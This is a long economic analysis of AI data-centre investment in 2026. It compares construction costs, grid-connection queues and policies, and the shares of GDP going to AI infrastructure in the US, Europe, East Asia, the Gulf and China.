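The effect is strongest near large rural sites. Meta expects up to 7,500 construction workers at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, more than a third of the surrounding parish's population, which means many must come from elsewhere. Only about 1,000 people will work there permanently. The peak workforce depends more on the pace of building than on the size of the project. Hyperion's announced cost rose at least fivefold, but the expected peak workforce rose by only half.

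Electricians will have data centre work only as long as companies keep starting new sites. Running a finished campus takes far fewer people than building it, so a region that trains electricians for one campus will need other projects for them afterwards.

### Building costs

Recent US data-centre campuses cost about $13–15 million per MW for buildings and power supply, excluding computers. The Bank of Italy's cost per rack implies only about $7 million per MW, partly because it leaves out the grid connection.

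A recent report by ConstructConnect, a firm that tracks building projects, put the average cost of building a data centre at $1,033 per square foot, up from just over $530 in both 2023 and 2024. Newer data centres fit far more computing power into each square foot, so the cost per MW has not necessarily risen as much.

For example, suppose a new building uses twice as much power per square foot as an older one. It would need about twice the electrical and cooling equipment but roughly the same structure. With the Bank of Italy's cost shares, its cost per square foot would be 79 per cent higher and its cost per MW about 10 per cent lower. On that assumption, greater power density would explain most of the increase that ConstructConnect found, and higher prices would account for the remaining 9 per cent or so.

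The average data centre has more than doubled in size since 2022, to nearly 700,000 square feet in the second quarter of 2026, according to Guckes and Bell (2026), economists at ConstructConnect. They suggest that companies may be building larger data centres to lower the cost of each unit of computing.

### Delays, cancellations and local opposition

Builders broke ground on 116 data centres worth $81.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $72.5 billion for all of 2025. These figures appear to count a project's whole value when work begins, whereas the Census Bureau spreads it over the construction period. Starts at this pace imply the Census figure will keep rising for some time. Basu expects approved projects to sustain the boom for "the next few quarters".

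Beyond that, the outlook depends on projects that have yet to start. An earlier ConstructConnect report listed 76 data centres, worth more than $88 billion, that were due to break ground within six months. If a third fell through, in line with the historical rate Brandsaas and colleagues found, about 25 projects worth $29 billion would be lost. The actual loss is probably smaller, since a developer that close to building has usually secured a site and most permits.

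Delays are common in other construction too. According to AIA's *January 2026 Consensus Construction Forecast* (2026), almost two thirds of contractors in a recent survey had seen at least one project postponed, scaled back or cancelled within six months. Common reasons included uncertain, reduced or overly expensive funding. The hyperscalers can pay for much of their building from their own cash, so they are less exposed to such delays than developers who rely on loans.

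Local opposition differs from other obstacles because money does not necessarily remove it. It became an issue in the November midterm elections, Peck reports, and comes from both parties.

Opposition has not yet reduced construction spending. Axios suggests it may even have brought some forward, since developers have a reason to break ground before the rules tighten. Refusals mostly affect projects that have not started, so they take time to show up in the spending figures. A project that a county rejects in late 2026 might not have added to spending until 2027, and if the developer moves it to another county, the national total may hardly change.

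## Europe: low spending and strained local grids

Slow planning and full grids already hold down national spending on AI in Europe. TS Lombard's June forecast puts eurozone spending at about 0.2 per cent of GDP in 2026, compared with 1.1–1.8 per cent in the United States. The eurozone figure may be somewhat low, but the gap in computing capacity is similar. In 2025 the US hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing and the EU less than 5 per cent, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Relative to GDP, the US had about ten times as much as the EU.

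### Why Europe spends less

Oxford Economics expects the gap in AI investment between the EU and the US to widen. Its January 2026 briefing, *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth*, attributes the gap to the EU's slow planning and building permission, shortage of cheap and reliable electricity, smaller supply of money for risky projects, and heavy reliance on imported hardware.

Delay probably matters more than the price of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 24 months in the US, 34 in the UK and 42 in Germany. In their model of a 100 MW data centre in the US, each year of delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the project's lifetime value, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million.

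On those figures, Germany's extra 18 months would cost a project about 8 per cent of its value. That could persuade a company to build in Texas instead, but it is too little to explain a tenfold gap. Much of the rest arises because the hyperscalers and most leading AI developers are American, build mainly at home and fund much of this investment from the profits of their existing businesses. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Europe has no company of this kind, so its developers depend more on outside investors.

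Europe imports most of its AI equipment, which reduces how much its AI spending adds to GDP, though not the spending itself. The US also imports most of its equipment, but American companies design most of the chips and sell most of the cloud services, so more of the profit goes to the US.

Europe makes little of this hardware, so its imports are a good test of whether a boom has happened. EU imports of AI-related hardware have been flat in recent years, according to the Oxford Economics study, as reported by DIGIT. Capital Economics, another consultancy, found that eurozone imports of computers and components had not grown since late 2022, while US imports had more than doubled, Jordan Daily reports. Eurozone production of these goods fell by about 35 per cent, so local factories did not make up the difference.

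Capital Economics forecast growth of about 2.5 per cent in the US and 1.0 per cent in the eurozone for 2026 and 2027, and named weaker AI investment as one cause of the gap. AI investment probably explains only a small part of it. In Furman's simulation, the AI buildout and the boom in AI share prices together added a little under 0.3 percentage points a year to US growth, less than a fifth of the gap.

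### Announced programmes and actual spending

The EU's main programmes are InvestAI, which the European Commission launched in February 2025, and the AI Champions Initiative, a group of private companies and investors. Together they aim to raise €40 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of EU GDP. Capital Economics considers these commitments largely aspirational. The target matches TS Lombard's estimate of eurozone spending in 2026, but Microsoft and Google also build data centres in Europe without help from either programme.

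InvestAI includes €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres with public backing. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but by June 2026 it had delayed its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 chips by that December.

In September 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $30 billion in the UK by 2028, but only $15 billion of that was capital expenditure. The British government plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030. Capital Economics found that British equipment investment had stagnated much as the eurozone's had, so there is little sign of a boom in Britain either.

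| | Amount | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| EU programmes, target | €40 billion a year | 0.2% |
| Gigafactories, if spread over five years | €4 billion a year | 0.02% |
| Eurozone, forecast spending in 2026 (TS Lombard) | – | about 0.2% |
| Microsoft's UK capex, 2025–2028 | $15 billion in total | about 0.1% |
| UK public computing, if spread over five years | £0.4 billion a year | about 0.01% |

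Forecasts of electricity use suggest that Europe's AI capital spending will stay low as a share of GDP. *Grids for data centres*, by the energy think tank Ember, forecasts that European data centres will use 168 TWh in 2030, up from 96 TWh in 2024. That is an average increase of 12 TWh a year, which would require about 2.2 GW of new capacity annually under Epoch AI's assumptions about utilisation. Even if all of that capacity were for AI, building it at $26–41 billion per GW would cost 0.2–0.3 per cent of European GDP a year.

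### Ireland: a fifth of the country's electricity

Europe's data centres used about 3 per cent of its electricity in 2024, but they are concentrated around a few cities. According to Ember, they used 33–42 per cent of the electricity in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt in 2023, and almost 80 per cent in Dublin.

Ireland has the most extreme national figures, which its statistics office, the CSO, publishes every year.

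| | Data centres' electricity use, GWh | Change on the year before | Share of metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | – | 5% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres accounted for more than three quarters of the growth in Ireland's electricity use between 2015 and 2025. All other customers together increased their use by only 8 per cent. The figures cover every kind of data centre, and many of Ireland's opened before the AI boom to run ordinary cloud services.

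Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, tightened the rules in November 2021, telling grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if doing so was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The regulator said it did not want a moratorium, but according to the law firm William Fry's briefing *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one in practice. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage grid, said in early 2022 that it did not expect to connect new data centres around Dublin until 2028.

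Even so, data centres' electricity use rose 91 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Companies that already had connection contracts could keep building and filling their sites, so the restrictions took years to slow growth. Other European countries that stop new connections should expect a similar lag.

The CRU replaced the 2021 direction in December 2025. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains that the new policy covers all new applications. Its main requirements are:

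- A data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum power it requests. This equipment must also sell into the wholesale market, so that it helps the wider system.
- New renewable projects in Ireland must produce at least 80 per cent of the electricity the data centre uses in a year. Developers have six years to get them running and cannot count projects that already have state support.
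- Grid operators must check whether the particular site is in a congested part of the network, instead of judging whole regions.

DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) notes that these criteria cover data centres with connections above 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW).

For example, a 100 MW data centre would use about 0.55 TWh a year under Epoch AI's assumptions, so it would need 0.44 TWh from new renewables. That takes about 170 MW of wind turbines averaging 30 per cent of their maximum output. At an illustrative €1.5 million per MW, the turbines would cost about €250 million, or 7–11 per cent of the cost of a complete AI campus of that size. The developer would also need 100 MW of backup generation or batteries, but both could earn money from electricity sales. Time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost, because wind farms need their own planning permission and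 grid connections.

The data centre industry has other complaints besides the rules. According to Whelan's *High electricity costs threaten Ireland's data centre and AI expansion*, speakers at an Irish energy conference called the country's electricity costs, the highest in Europe, a key problem for the industry. Amazon's cloud business, which has 14 data centres in Ireland, called for faster planning decisions and better infrastructure.

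EirGrid still expects data centres to use 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31 per cent of Irish electricity. Its forecast for 2025 was 9.4 TWh, but the CSO measured 7.7 TWh, so EirGrid may be counting more sites or assuming that they fill up faster. The 2034 figure is still plausible, because use would reach almost 14 TWh if it kept rising each year by as much as it did in 2025.

Ireland's spending on data centres would look misleadingly small as a share of GDP, because foreign companies book large profits and hold patents and leased aircraft there, which inflates GDP without adding much to Irish incomes. In 2015, when some multinationals moved assets to Ireland, its GDP grew by about a quarter. Ireland's Central Statistics Office therefore also publishes modified gross national income, which strips out much of this activity. In 2024 it was about €320 billion, compared with a GDP of about €560 billion.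 A €2 billion data centre would be 0.36 per cent of GDP but 0.63 per cent of modified national income. Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use is a better measure of their burden on the country.

### Norway, Finland and Denmark

Long queues for power in Europe's established data centre cities have pushed developers north and south. *AI Weekly* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG, describes the Nordic countries and southern Europe as becoming main destinations for high-density computing.

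Norway's best-known project is Stargate Norway, which OpenAI announced in July 2025 with the investment group Aker and the developer Nscale. Reuters' *OpenAI to build its first European data centre in Norway, with partners* (2025) describes a $1 billion facility that would initially hold 100,000 Nvidia processors, with a possible tenfold expansion. But according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive Stargate datacentre in Norway*, the $1 billion covers only a first phase of 20 MW. That is enough for fewer than 9,000 processors at the power use in Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark.

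All 100,000 would need about 240 MW. AlgorithmWatch's *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society* puts the site's planned capacity at up to 290 MW. At $26–41 billion per GW, 290 MW would cost $7.5–12 billion, or 1.5–2.4 per cent of Norway's GDP. If that spending were spread over three years, this campus alone could account for all of the 0.7 per cent of GDP that TS Lombard forecasts for Norway in 2026.

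A data centre for TikTok near Hamar is also large by Norwegian standards. Datacenter Forum's *Report data center investment TikTok is a boost for Norwegian economy* puts the total investment at 29 billion kroner, or about 0.5 per cent of Norway's annual GDP, and the number of permanent jobs at around 300.

Norway's grid has room for only some of the data centres developers want to build. The grid operator has reserved 2,691 MW for new data centres, and projects that need another 4,390 MW are waiting, according to the Norwegian government's *A data centre industry for a greener future*. The energy regulator expects data centres to use 6 TWh in 2030, up from 2.5 TWh in 2024. If the reserved capacity alone ran at half power on average, it would use almost 12 TWh. The regulator must therefore expect many of these projects to open late, stay partly empty or never open.

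A country's AI capital spending as a share of GDP can change quickly. In Finland, Google (2026) plans to invest at least €13 billion in 2027 and 2028. That is €6.5 billion a year, or about 2.3 per cent of Finnish GDP, a higher share than all companies together reach in the US in 2026. According to *Meet the data center capital of Europe* (Hong, 2026), Microsoft, TikTok and Google have together committed more than $30.2 billion to Finland. That is about 9 per cent of one year's Finnish GDP.

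Google's €13 billion investment in Finland should add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finnish GDP in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Google to invest €13 billion in Finnish AI infrastructure* (2026). The two-year total is 55 per cent of the spending, more than double the quarter that Furman's import assumptions imply for the US. Either buildings and power projects make up most of the investment, or the estimate includes extra spending by suppliers and their workers.

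Google has also agreed to buy up to half the output of the Loviisa nuclear plant for 22 years, which will help keep the plant open until 2050. The plant's owner, Fortum, had already received a licence in 2023 to run it until then, so the deal may do more to secure Fortum's income than to add to Finland's supply.

*Finland risks strained power supply after Google AI deal, opposition warns* (Lehto) reports that opposition parties responded by calling for a national permit system for data centres. Centre Party leader Antti Kaikkonen complained that nobody was looking after the overall picture. The Social Democrats, who lead the polls before April's election, welcome the investment but worry about electricity prices. The prime minister, Petteri Orpo, says prices will remain under control.

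According to the IEA's November outlook, Denmark and Finland, like Texas and Northern Virginia, have far more data centres planned than their grids can support. The agency does not expect developers to build all of them. Ember cites forecasts that data centres' electricity demand will triple in Denmark, Sweden and Norway, so developers who went north to avoid grid queues could face them there too.

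### Britain's queue and growth zones

In Great Britain, large users had contracts to connect 125 GW of new demand by June 2025, up from 41 GW seven months earlier. About 73 GW of that was for some 315 data centre projects, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Peak demand on the whole British grid in 2025 was 45 GW. By comparison, Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the 93 large "AI factories" in the IEA's outlook have a projected capacity of about 50 GW.

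Most of the queue must be speculative, because 73 GW of AI campuses, at $26–41 billion per GW, would cost between half and three quarters of a year's British GDP. *The new race for power*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, cites the grid operator's narrower count of 71 data centres, needing about 20 GW, that have a financial commitment and a final decision to invest. Building even those as AI campuses over a decade would cost 1.3–2 per cent of GDP a year, matching the current US share.

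Ofgem blames the low cost of joining the queue and staying in it. A developer can hold a place without a customer or financing, in the hope that the connection becomes valuable. This delays projects that are ready to build and misleads network companies about where to put new lines.

In July 2026 Ofgem proposed that data centres above 40 MW put up a refundable fee of £237,500–712,500 per MW, which they would lose if they dropped out. They would also have to prove at set stages that they had a credible customer, financing and orders for electrical equipment, or risk losing their place in the connection queue. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a comparison of connection policies, describes such minimum requirements as simple to impose and easy to comply with.

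The fee could clear much of the queue. At Ofgem's range of 2.5–7.5 per cent of average project cost, keeping all 73 GW in place would require guarantees of £17–52 billion, which implies an average cost of about £9.5 million per MW. That is close to the US cost of buildings and power supply without computers, so the fee would be only about 1–4 per cent of the cost of a fully equipped campus. A company that intends to build could easily afford that, while a speculator with a 100 MW connection offer and no customer would have to risk £24–71 million. Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026.

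The government is also trying to move favoured projects ahead by designating AI growth zones, where it promises faster planning decisions and better access to power. It had named five by January 2026: Culham in Oxfordshire, north-east England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. Each zone is meant to have at least 500 MW by 2030. The combined minimum of 2.5 GW is about 3 per cent of the data centre capacity in the queue.

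If companies filled all five zones with AI campuses over five years, they would spend roughly 0.3–0.5 per cent of British GDP a year, well above the eurozone's present share but far below that of the US. Scottish sites have an advantage because a grid connection takes roughly three years there and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* adds a support service for important projects that face delays. These measures mainly change who connects first, and the total capacity that can connect still depends on new lines and power plants.

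### Building computing capacity or renting it

Economists and policy researchers disagree about how much Europe's low spending matters. ING argues in *Data centre divide* that the shortfall threatens Europe's future growth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more concerned with political power, because they expect the countries that host the computers to influence who controls AI and how people use it.

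However, European companies can rent computing power from American providers, which then bear the risk of overbuilding. Chips lose value quickly, so a company that waits can buy better ones later. Europe's productivity also depends more on how widely businesses use AI than on where the servers are. Capital Economics noted that 13.5 per cent of European companies used AI in 2024, compared with 20–40 per cent in the US. European firms could already rent the same models, so a lack of local data centres does not explain that gap.

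However, renting is expensive while computing is scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices, or about $24 billion a year per GW. That is almost as much as the lowest estimate of what the same capacity costs to build. Renting will have been the right choice if prices fall sharply, but if they stay high, Europe will keep paying American owners for capacity it could have built. Renting also leaves Europe exposed if American providers put their own customers first during a shortage, or if a political dispute cuts off access.

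For now, renting is the better choice for most of what Europe needs, but only if it also prepares its grids. If Europe later wanted its own capacity, it could buy chips within months or a few years, but new high-voltage lines take much longer. Factories, heat pumps and electric cars could also use the connections and substations if demand for AI disappointed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear that Europe will fall behind, but they also advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidising data centres.

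Hosting American-owned data centres, as Finland does, is a compromise between the two. Google bears the risk that its chips lose their value, and Finland gets construction work and some tax revenue. Finnish households and industry share the electricity supply with Google and, like Entergy's customers in Louisiana, could be left with costs if a data centre's owner pulled out.

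## East Asia and the Gulf: suppliers, hosts and China

Taiwan and South Korea host few large AI data centres, but they sell much of the equipment inside American ones. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) want to host data centres for foreign companies, as Finland does. China builds mainly for its own companies and has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips.

Other economies will supply 58 per cent of the US hyperscalers' AI capex in 2026, according to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *AI investment surge set to lift global economic growth and reshape trade* (2026). That is about $430 billion of the $740 billion the bank forecasts. Electronics manufacturers gain a third of the extra economic activity.

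Furman's import share for the US is higher, at 75 per cent, possibly because it includes the full price of imported servers, with Nvidia's profit, while the bank's figure may include only what other economies earn from them.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's statistics office expects GDP to grow by 13.28 per cent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). In November 2025 it had forecast 3.54 per cent (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's GDP growth forecast raised to 7.71% for 2026*, 2026). The Bank of Korea has also raised its forecast for South Korea repeatedly, but only to 3.9 per cent.

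| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth, 2026 forecast | 13.28% | 3.9% |
| Growth in real exports, 2026 forecast | 23.96% | 10.3% |
| Growth in household spending, 2026 forecast | 4.74% | 1.8% |
| Real GDP growth, 2027 forecast | 6.51% | 4.1% |

The export forecast for South Korea comes from KDI (2026), the Korea Development Institute, a government-funded research body.

South Korea's growth looks modest compared with its export earnings. Exports in November were $121.6 billion, double the figure a year earlier, and chip exports rose 265 per cent to $63 billion, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chips accounted for three quarters of the increase in total exports. Computer exports, which include the solid-state drives AI data centres use for storage, rose fivefold to $7.1 billion.

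Most of this increase came from higher prices. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. As chip makers shift production to HBM, they have less capacity for ordinary memory, so its price rises too. The price of one standard memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November (Park, *Korea's November Exports Hit a Record $121.6 Billion*, 2026). Real GDP therefore captures only a small part of the boom. In current prices, South Korea's GDP grew by 21.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, and chips accounted for 70 per cent of that growth (IntelliNews, *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks*, 2026).

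Taiwan is selling far more goods than a year ago, and at higher prices. In the third quarter its goods exports rose 44.6 per cent in dollars, while real exports of goods and services rose 21.7 per cent, according to Huang (2026), in *A 48-Year High: Growth to Top 13% This Year*. The statistics office expects goods exports of $938.6 billion in 2026, equivalent to about 85 per cent of GDP. Exporters produce a smaller share of GDP than that, because the value of exports includes imported components.

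Taiwan's GDP in the third quarter was 14.39 per cent higher than a year earlier. Capital formation, which is mostly investment, contributed 6.41 points of that growth, and exports minus imports contributed 4.84. Taiwan has an investment boom of its own because its manufacturers are expanding their factories to meet AI demand. Imports of chip-making equipment rose by 36 per cent.

These factories make AI hardware, but they are not AI infrastructure in the narrow sense of data centres and their equipment. Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI investment outside the US may include Korean companies' chip factories, which would help explain why it is so much higher than TS Lombard's.

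South Korea has no publicly known large AI computing site in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They estimate that a project there takes about 40 months from approval to running chips, almost as long as in Germany, partly because grid improvements are often late.

### Who gains within the two countries

Chip makers and their shareholders have gained the most so far. *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports an estimate by the Bank of Korea's governor, Shin Hyun-song, that South Korean chip companies will make operating profits of nearly 700 trillion won ($520 billion) in 2026, more than a fifth of national income. Yet household spending fell by 0.2 per cent in the third quarter, its first fall in nearly four years. Shin expects the profits to reach the rest of the economy through taxes, dividends and investment, but says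 this will take time. KDI expects employment to rise by only 120,000 in 2026.

Taiwan's gains are also uneven. Manufacturing output grew by 21.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter, while hotels and restaurants grew by 1.5 per cent. The electronics industry employs only about 1 million of Taiwan's 11 million workers, Focus Taiwan reported. Rising share prices have spread some of the gains more widely, and household spending grew by 5.5 per cent. A fall in share prices could quickly reverse this. Shin blames part of South Korea's weak consumption on a fall in chip companies' shares.

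### If American spending slows

Economic growth in Taiwan and South Korea would slow even if US companies held their AI spending steady. Forecasters already expect spending to grow more slowly. IntelliNews cites Gartner's projection that growth in world spending on AI infrastructure will fall from 61 per cent in 2026 to 19 per cent by 2028. It also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence projection of a steeper fall, from 95 to 13 per cent, for the largest American and Chinese technology companies.

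The Bank of Korea's pessimistic scenario is a milder shock, in which slower AI investment and worse financial conditions lower South Korea's growth in 2027 by 0.7 percentage points, to about 3.4 per cent. Stronger AI investment and a broader boost to domestic demand would add 0.5 points, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Korea raises growth forecast for 2027 to 4.1%* (2026). An outright fall in AI investment would be much worse. KDI warns that South Korea's growth could drop sharply if American companies delayed or cut back data centres.

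South Korea is now more exposed to a fall in chip output because chips make up a larger share of its GDP. Computers, electronics and optical goods, a group that includes chips, averaged 7.5 per cent of GDP in current prices in 2022–2025 and reached 20.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Lee Do-hoon (2026), in *Bank of Korea Lifts Next Year's Growth Forecast to 4.1%*. Statisticians use these shares as weights when they calculate real growth, so a 10 per cent fall in the industry's output would lower GDP by about 2.1 per cent at the new share, compared with about 0.75 per cent at the old one.

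Forecasts of real growth largely leave out the damage that a fall in chip prices would do. At November's rate, South Korea exports about $750 billion of chips a year. If prices fell by a third and factories shipped the same number of chips, export income would drop by $250 billion, or roughly a tenth of national income. Real GDP would barely change at first, but company profits, tax revenue and share prices would fall, and spending would follow. Memory prices have always moved in cycles, so this is probably South Korea's larger risk. The price of flash memory, which is used for storage, already fell by 8 per cent in November.

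Taiwan depends more on volumes and on its own factory building. Net exports and capital formation together supplied 11.25 of the 14.39 percentage points of growth in the third quarter. If both had stopped growing, the economy would have grown by about 3 per cent, close to what the statistics office expected for 2026 before the latest surge. If export orders fell, investment would fall at the same time, because chip makers would have little reason to keep expanding.

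Long-term supply contracts offer both countries some protection. Taiwan's statistics office reports that major customers are using them to secure production capacity, and Shin cites them as a reason for confidence in the 2027 forecast. However, this protection depends on customers' ability to pay. The Bank of Korea has warned about chip suppliers that finance their own customers' purchases and about off-balance-sheet borrowing for data centres.

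Taiwan's statistics office also lists two political risks in the United States. Washington could tighten export controls on AI technology, and local opposition could lead states or counties to restrict data centres. Tariffs look like a smaller threat to demand. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a 20 per cent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan costs a 100 MW US data centre $172 million over its life, or less than 2 per cent of its value, if buyers bear 60 per cent of the tariff and suppliers absorb the rest.

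### Japan

Japan is both a supplier and a host, though each role is smaller relative to its economy. Its companies sell chip-making machines, silicon wafers and specialist chemicals, so they gain when Taiwanese and Korean factories expand. It has no company as central to AI hardware as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, or the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

Japan hosts American cloud companies that want to serve local customers. Amazon said in January 2024 that it would invest 2.26 trillion yen in its Japanese cloud business by 2027. Spread over five years, that is less than 0.1 per cent of Japan's GDP a year. The Japanese investment group SoftBank has put much of its money into OpenAI and American data centres.

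### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

The Gulf's announced plans are very large relative to its economies. In May 2025, OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several American partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW computing cluster inside a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. They expected the first 200 MW to open in 2026. Saudi Arabia launched an AI company, Humain, in the same month, with a target of 1.9 GW by 2030. By August 2025, Humain had started building two sites, each with an initial capacity of up to 100 MW.

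The table prices these plans at $26–41 billion per GW, the range for a complete campus, and assumes a GDP of about $550 billion for the UAE and $1.2 trillion for Saudi Arabia.

| | Capacity | Cost, $ billion | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 0.2 GW | 5–8 | 1–1.5% |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 26–41 | 5–7% |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 130–205 | 24–37% |
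| Humain's first two sites | 0.2 GW | 5–8 | about 0.5% |
| Humain's 2030 target | 1.9 GW | 49–78 | 4–6% |

Building the 1 GW cluster over three years would take 1.6–2.5 per cent of the UAE's GDP each year, at or above the current US share. Finishing the whole campus would take far longer or need much more foreign money. TS Lombard forecasts that Saudi Arabia will spend 0.7 per cent of GDP in 2026, a little over $8 billion. Humain's target would need $10–16 billion a year for five years, so the country is probably spending less than its plan requires.

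State-linked investors pay much of the cost. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. State money makes the projects less dependent on lenders, but they still need US export licences for the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each receive chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. At the power use in Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark, 35,000 processors need about 83 MW, less than half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

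Speed matters more to the Gulf's appeal for data centres than cheap energy, its best-known attraction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE first among ten countries for the value of a data centre, mainly because a project there takes about 22 months, compared with 24 in the US. Under their main assumptions, electricity costs less than 5 per cent of a US data centre's revenue. A 50 per cent rise in the electricity price would lower the data centre's lifetime value by $221 million, about as much as a five-month delay, and a similar price cut would presumably raise it by about the same amount. The Gulf's heat also offsets some of the benefit of cheap energy by making cooling less efficient.

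Their ranking leaves out the war that began in February 2026 between Iran and the US and Israel. The war disrupted ports that bring in building materials, and Iran's military has threatened Stargate UAE. If the war delays projects by six months, raises building costs by 10 per cent and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of capex, returns in the UAE fall to 1.7 per cent below those in the US. In a longer war, with a year's delay, 20 per cent higher building costs and a 1 per cent premium, the gap widens to 7.8 per cent and the UAE drops to sixth.

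Insurance alone could cancel the benefit of cheap power. A 100 MW campus uses about 0.55 TWh a year under Epoch AI's assumptions, so paying $50 per megawatt-hour instead of $100 would save about $27 million a year. A 1 per cent premium on a campus that cost $2.6–4.1 billion is $26–41 million. One quote during the fighting was 5 per cent, or $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that price, owners might insure only part of a site or delay building.

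### China: plenty of power, few advanced chips

TS Lombard's estimate for China, 0.4 per cent of GDP, comes to about $80 billion. Company figures give a similar order of magnitude. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, planned capex of 160 billion yuan for 2026. Tencent's capex was 77 billion yuan in 2024. Together these come to about 360 billion yuan ($50 billion) a year, or 0.26 per cent of GDP. This is probably too low for 2026, since the Alibaba and Tencent figures are older.

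The research firm TrendForce gives a more recent total but does not separate the Chinese companies. It expects capex by the five American hyperscalers and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to rise by 106 per cent to $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Subtracting $795 billion for the American five leaves about $160 billion, or 0.8 per cent of China's GDP. This is probably too high, because the same subtraction for 2025 leaves only about $30 billion, and a fivefold rise in one year is hard to believe. TrendForce probably uses higher figures for the American companies in 2026. If its US total were 10 per cent above $795 billion, the Chinese remainder would halve, to about the level of TS Lombard's estimate.

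China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US, so power is not what holds it back. A national programme steers data centres to inland regions with cheap power, including Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs a large data centre at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an older model used as a common unit. Its computing equipment has a power capacity of 170 MW, and the site cost $6.4 billion.

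Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 18 per cent of the power capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, but only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, according to a November 2026 comparison by Epoch AI. Colossus 2 therefore gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data centre had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger is more than two years behind the record. Epoch AI expects Horinger's cost to double and its computing capacity to rise by about 75 per cent by early 2028.

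The main cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US export rules restrict sales of the most advanced memory to China, and Chinese producers make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which together give it about 200 times Huawei's total computing output. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte grows to nine times, so its total output is still about 100 times Huawei's.

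This shortage holds down China's AI capital spending as a share of GDP. Tencent said in November 2025 that the shortage would keep its capex for the year below its guidance. A change in American policy could therefore raise the share quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that 3 million H200 chips, a more powerful successor to the H100, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $90 billion, more than TS Lombard's estimate of all Chinese data centre spending in 2026.

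### Why China's share is hard to compare

Lower prices reduce China's AI spending as a share of GDP without reducing what it builds. If the same building and power supply cost $13 billion in the US and $7 billion in China, Chinese investment looks much smaller for the same capacity. The effect is strongest for construction, land and electrical equipment, which China supplies itself at local wages and prices.

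Computing equipment at Horinger cost about $38 billion per GW, compared with Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per GW of server power for a typical data centre. But Horinger's chips do much less computing per watt, so the cost per H100 equivalent is about $79,000, compared with roughly $36,000 for Colossus 2 at Epoch AI's typical cost. A given share of GDP may therefore buy China more buildings and power than it would buy the US, but less computing.

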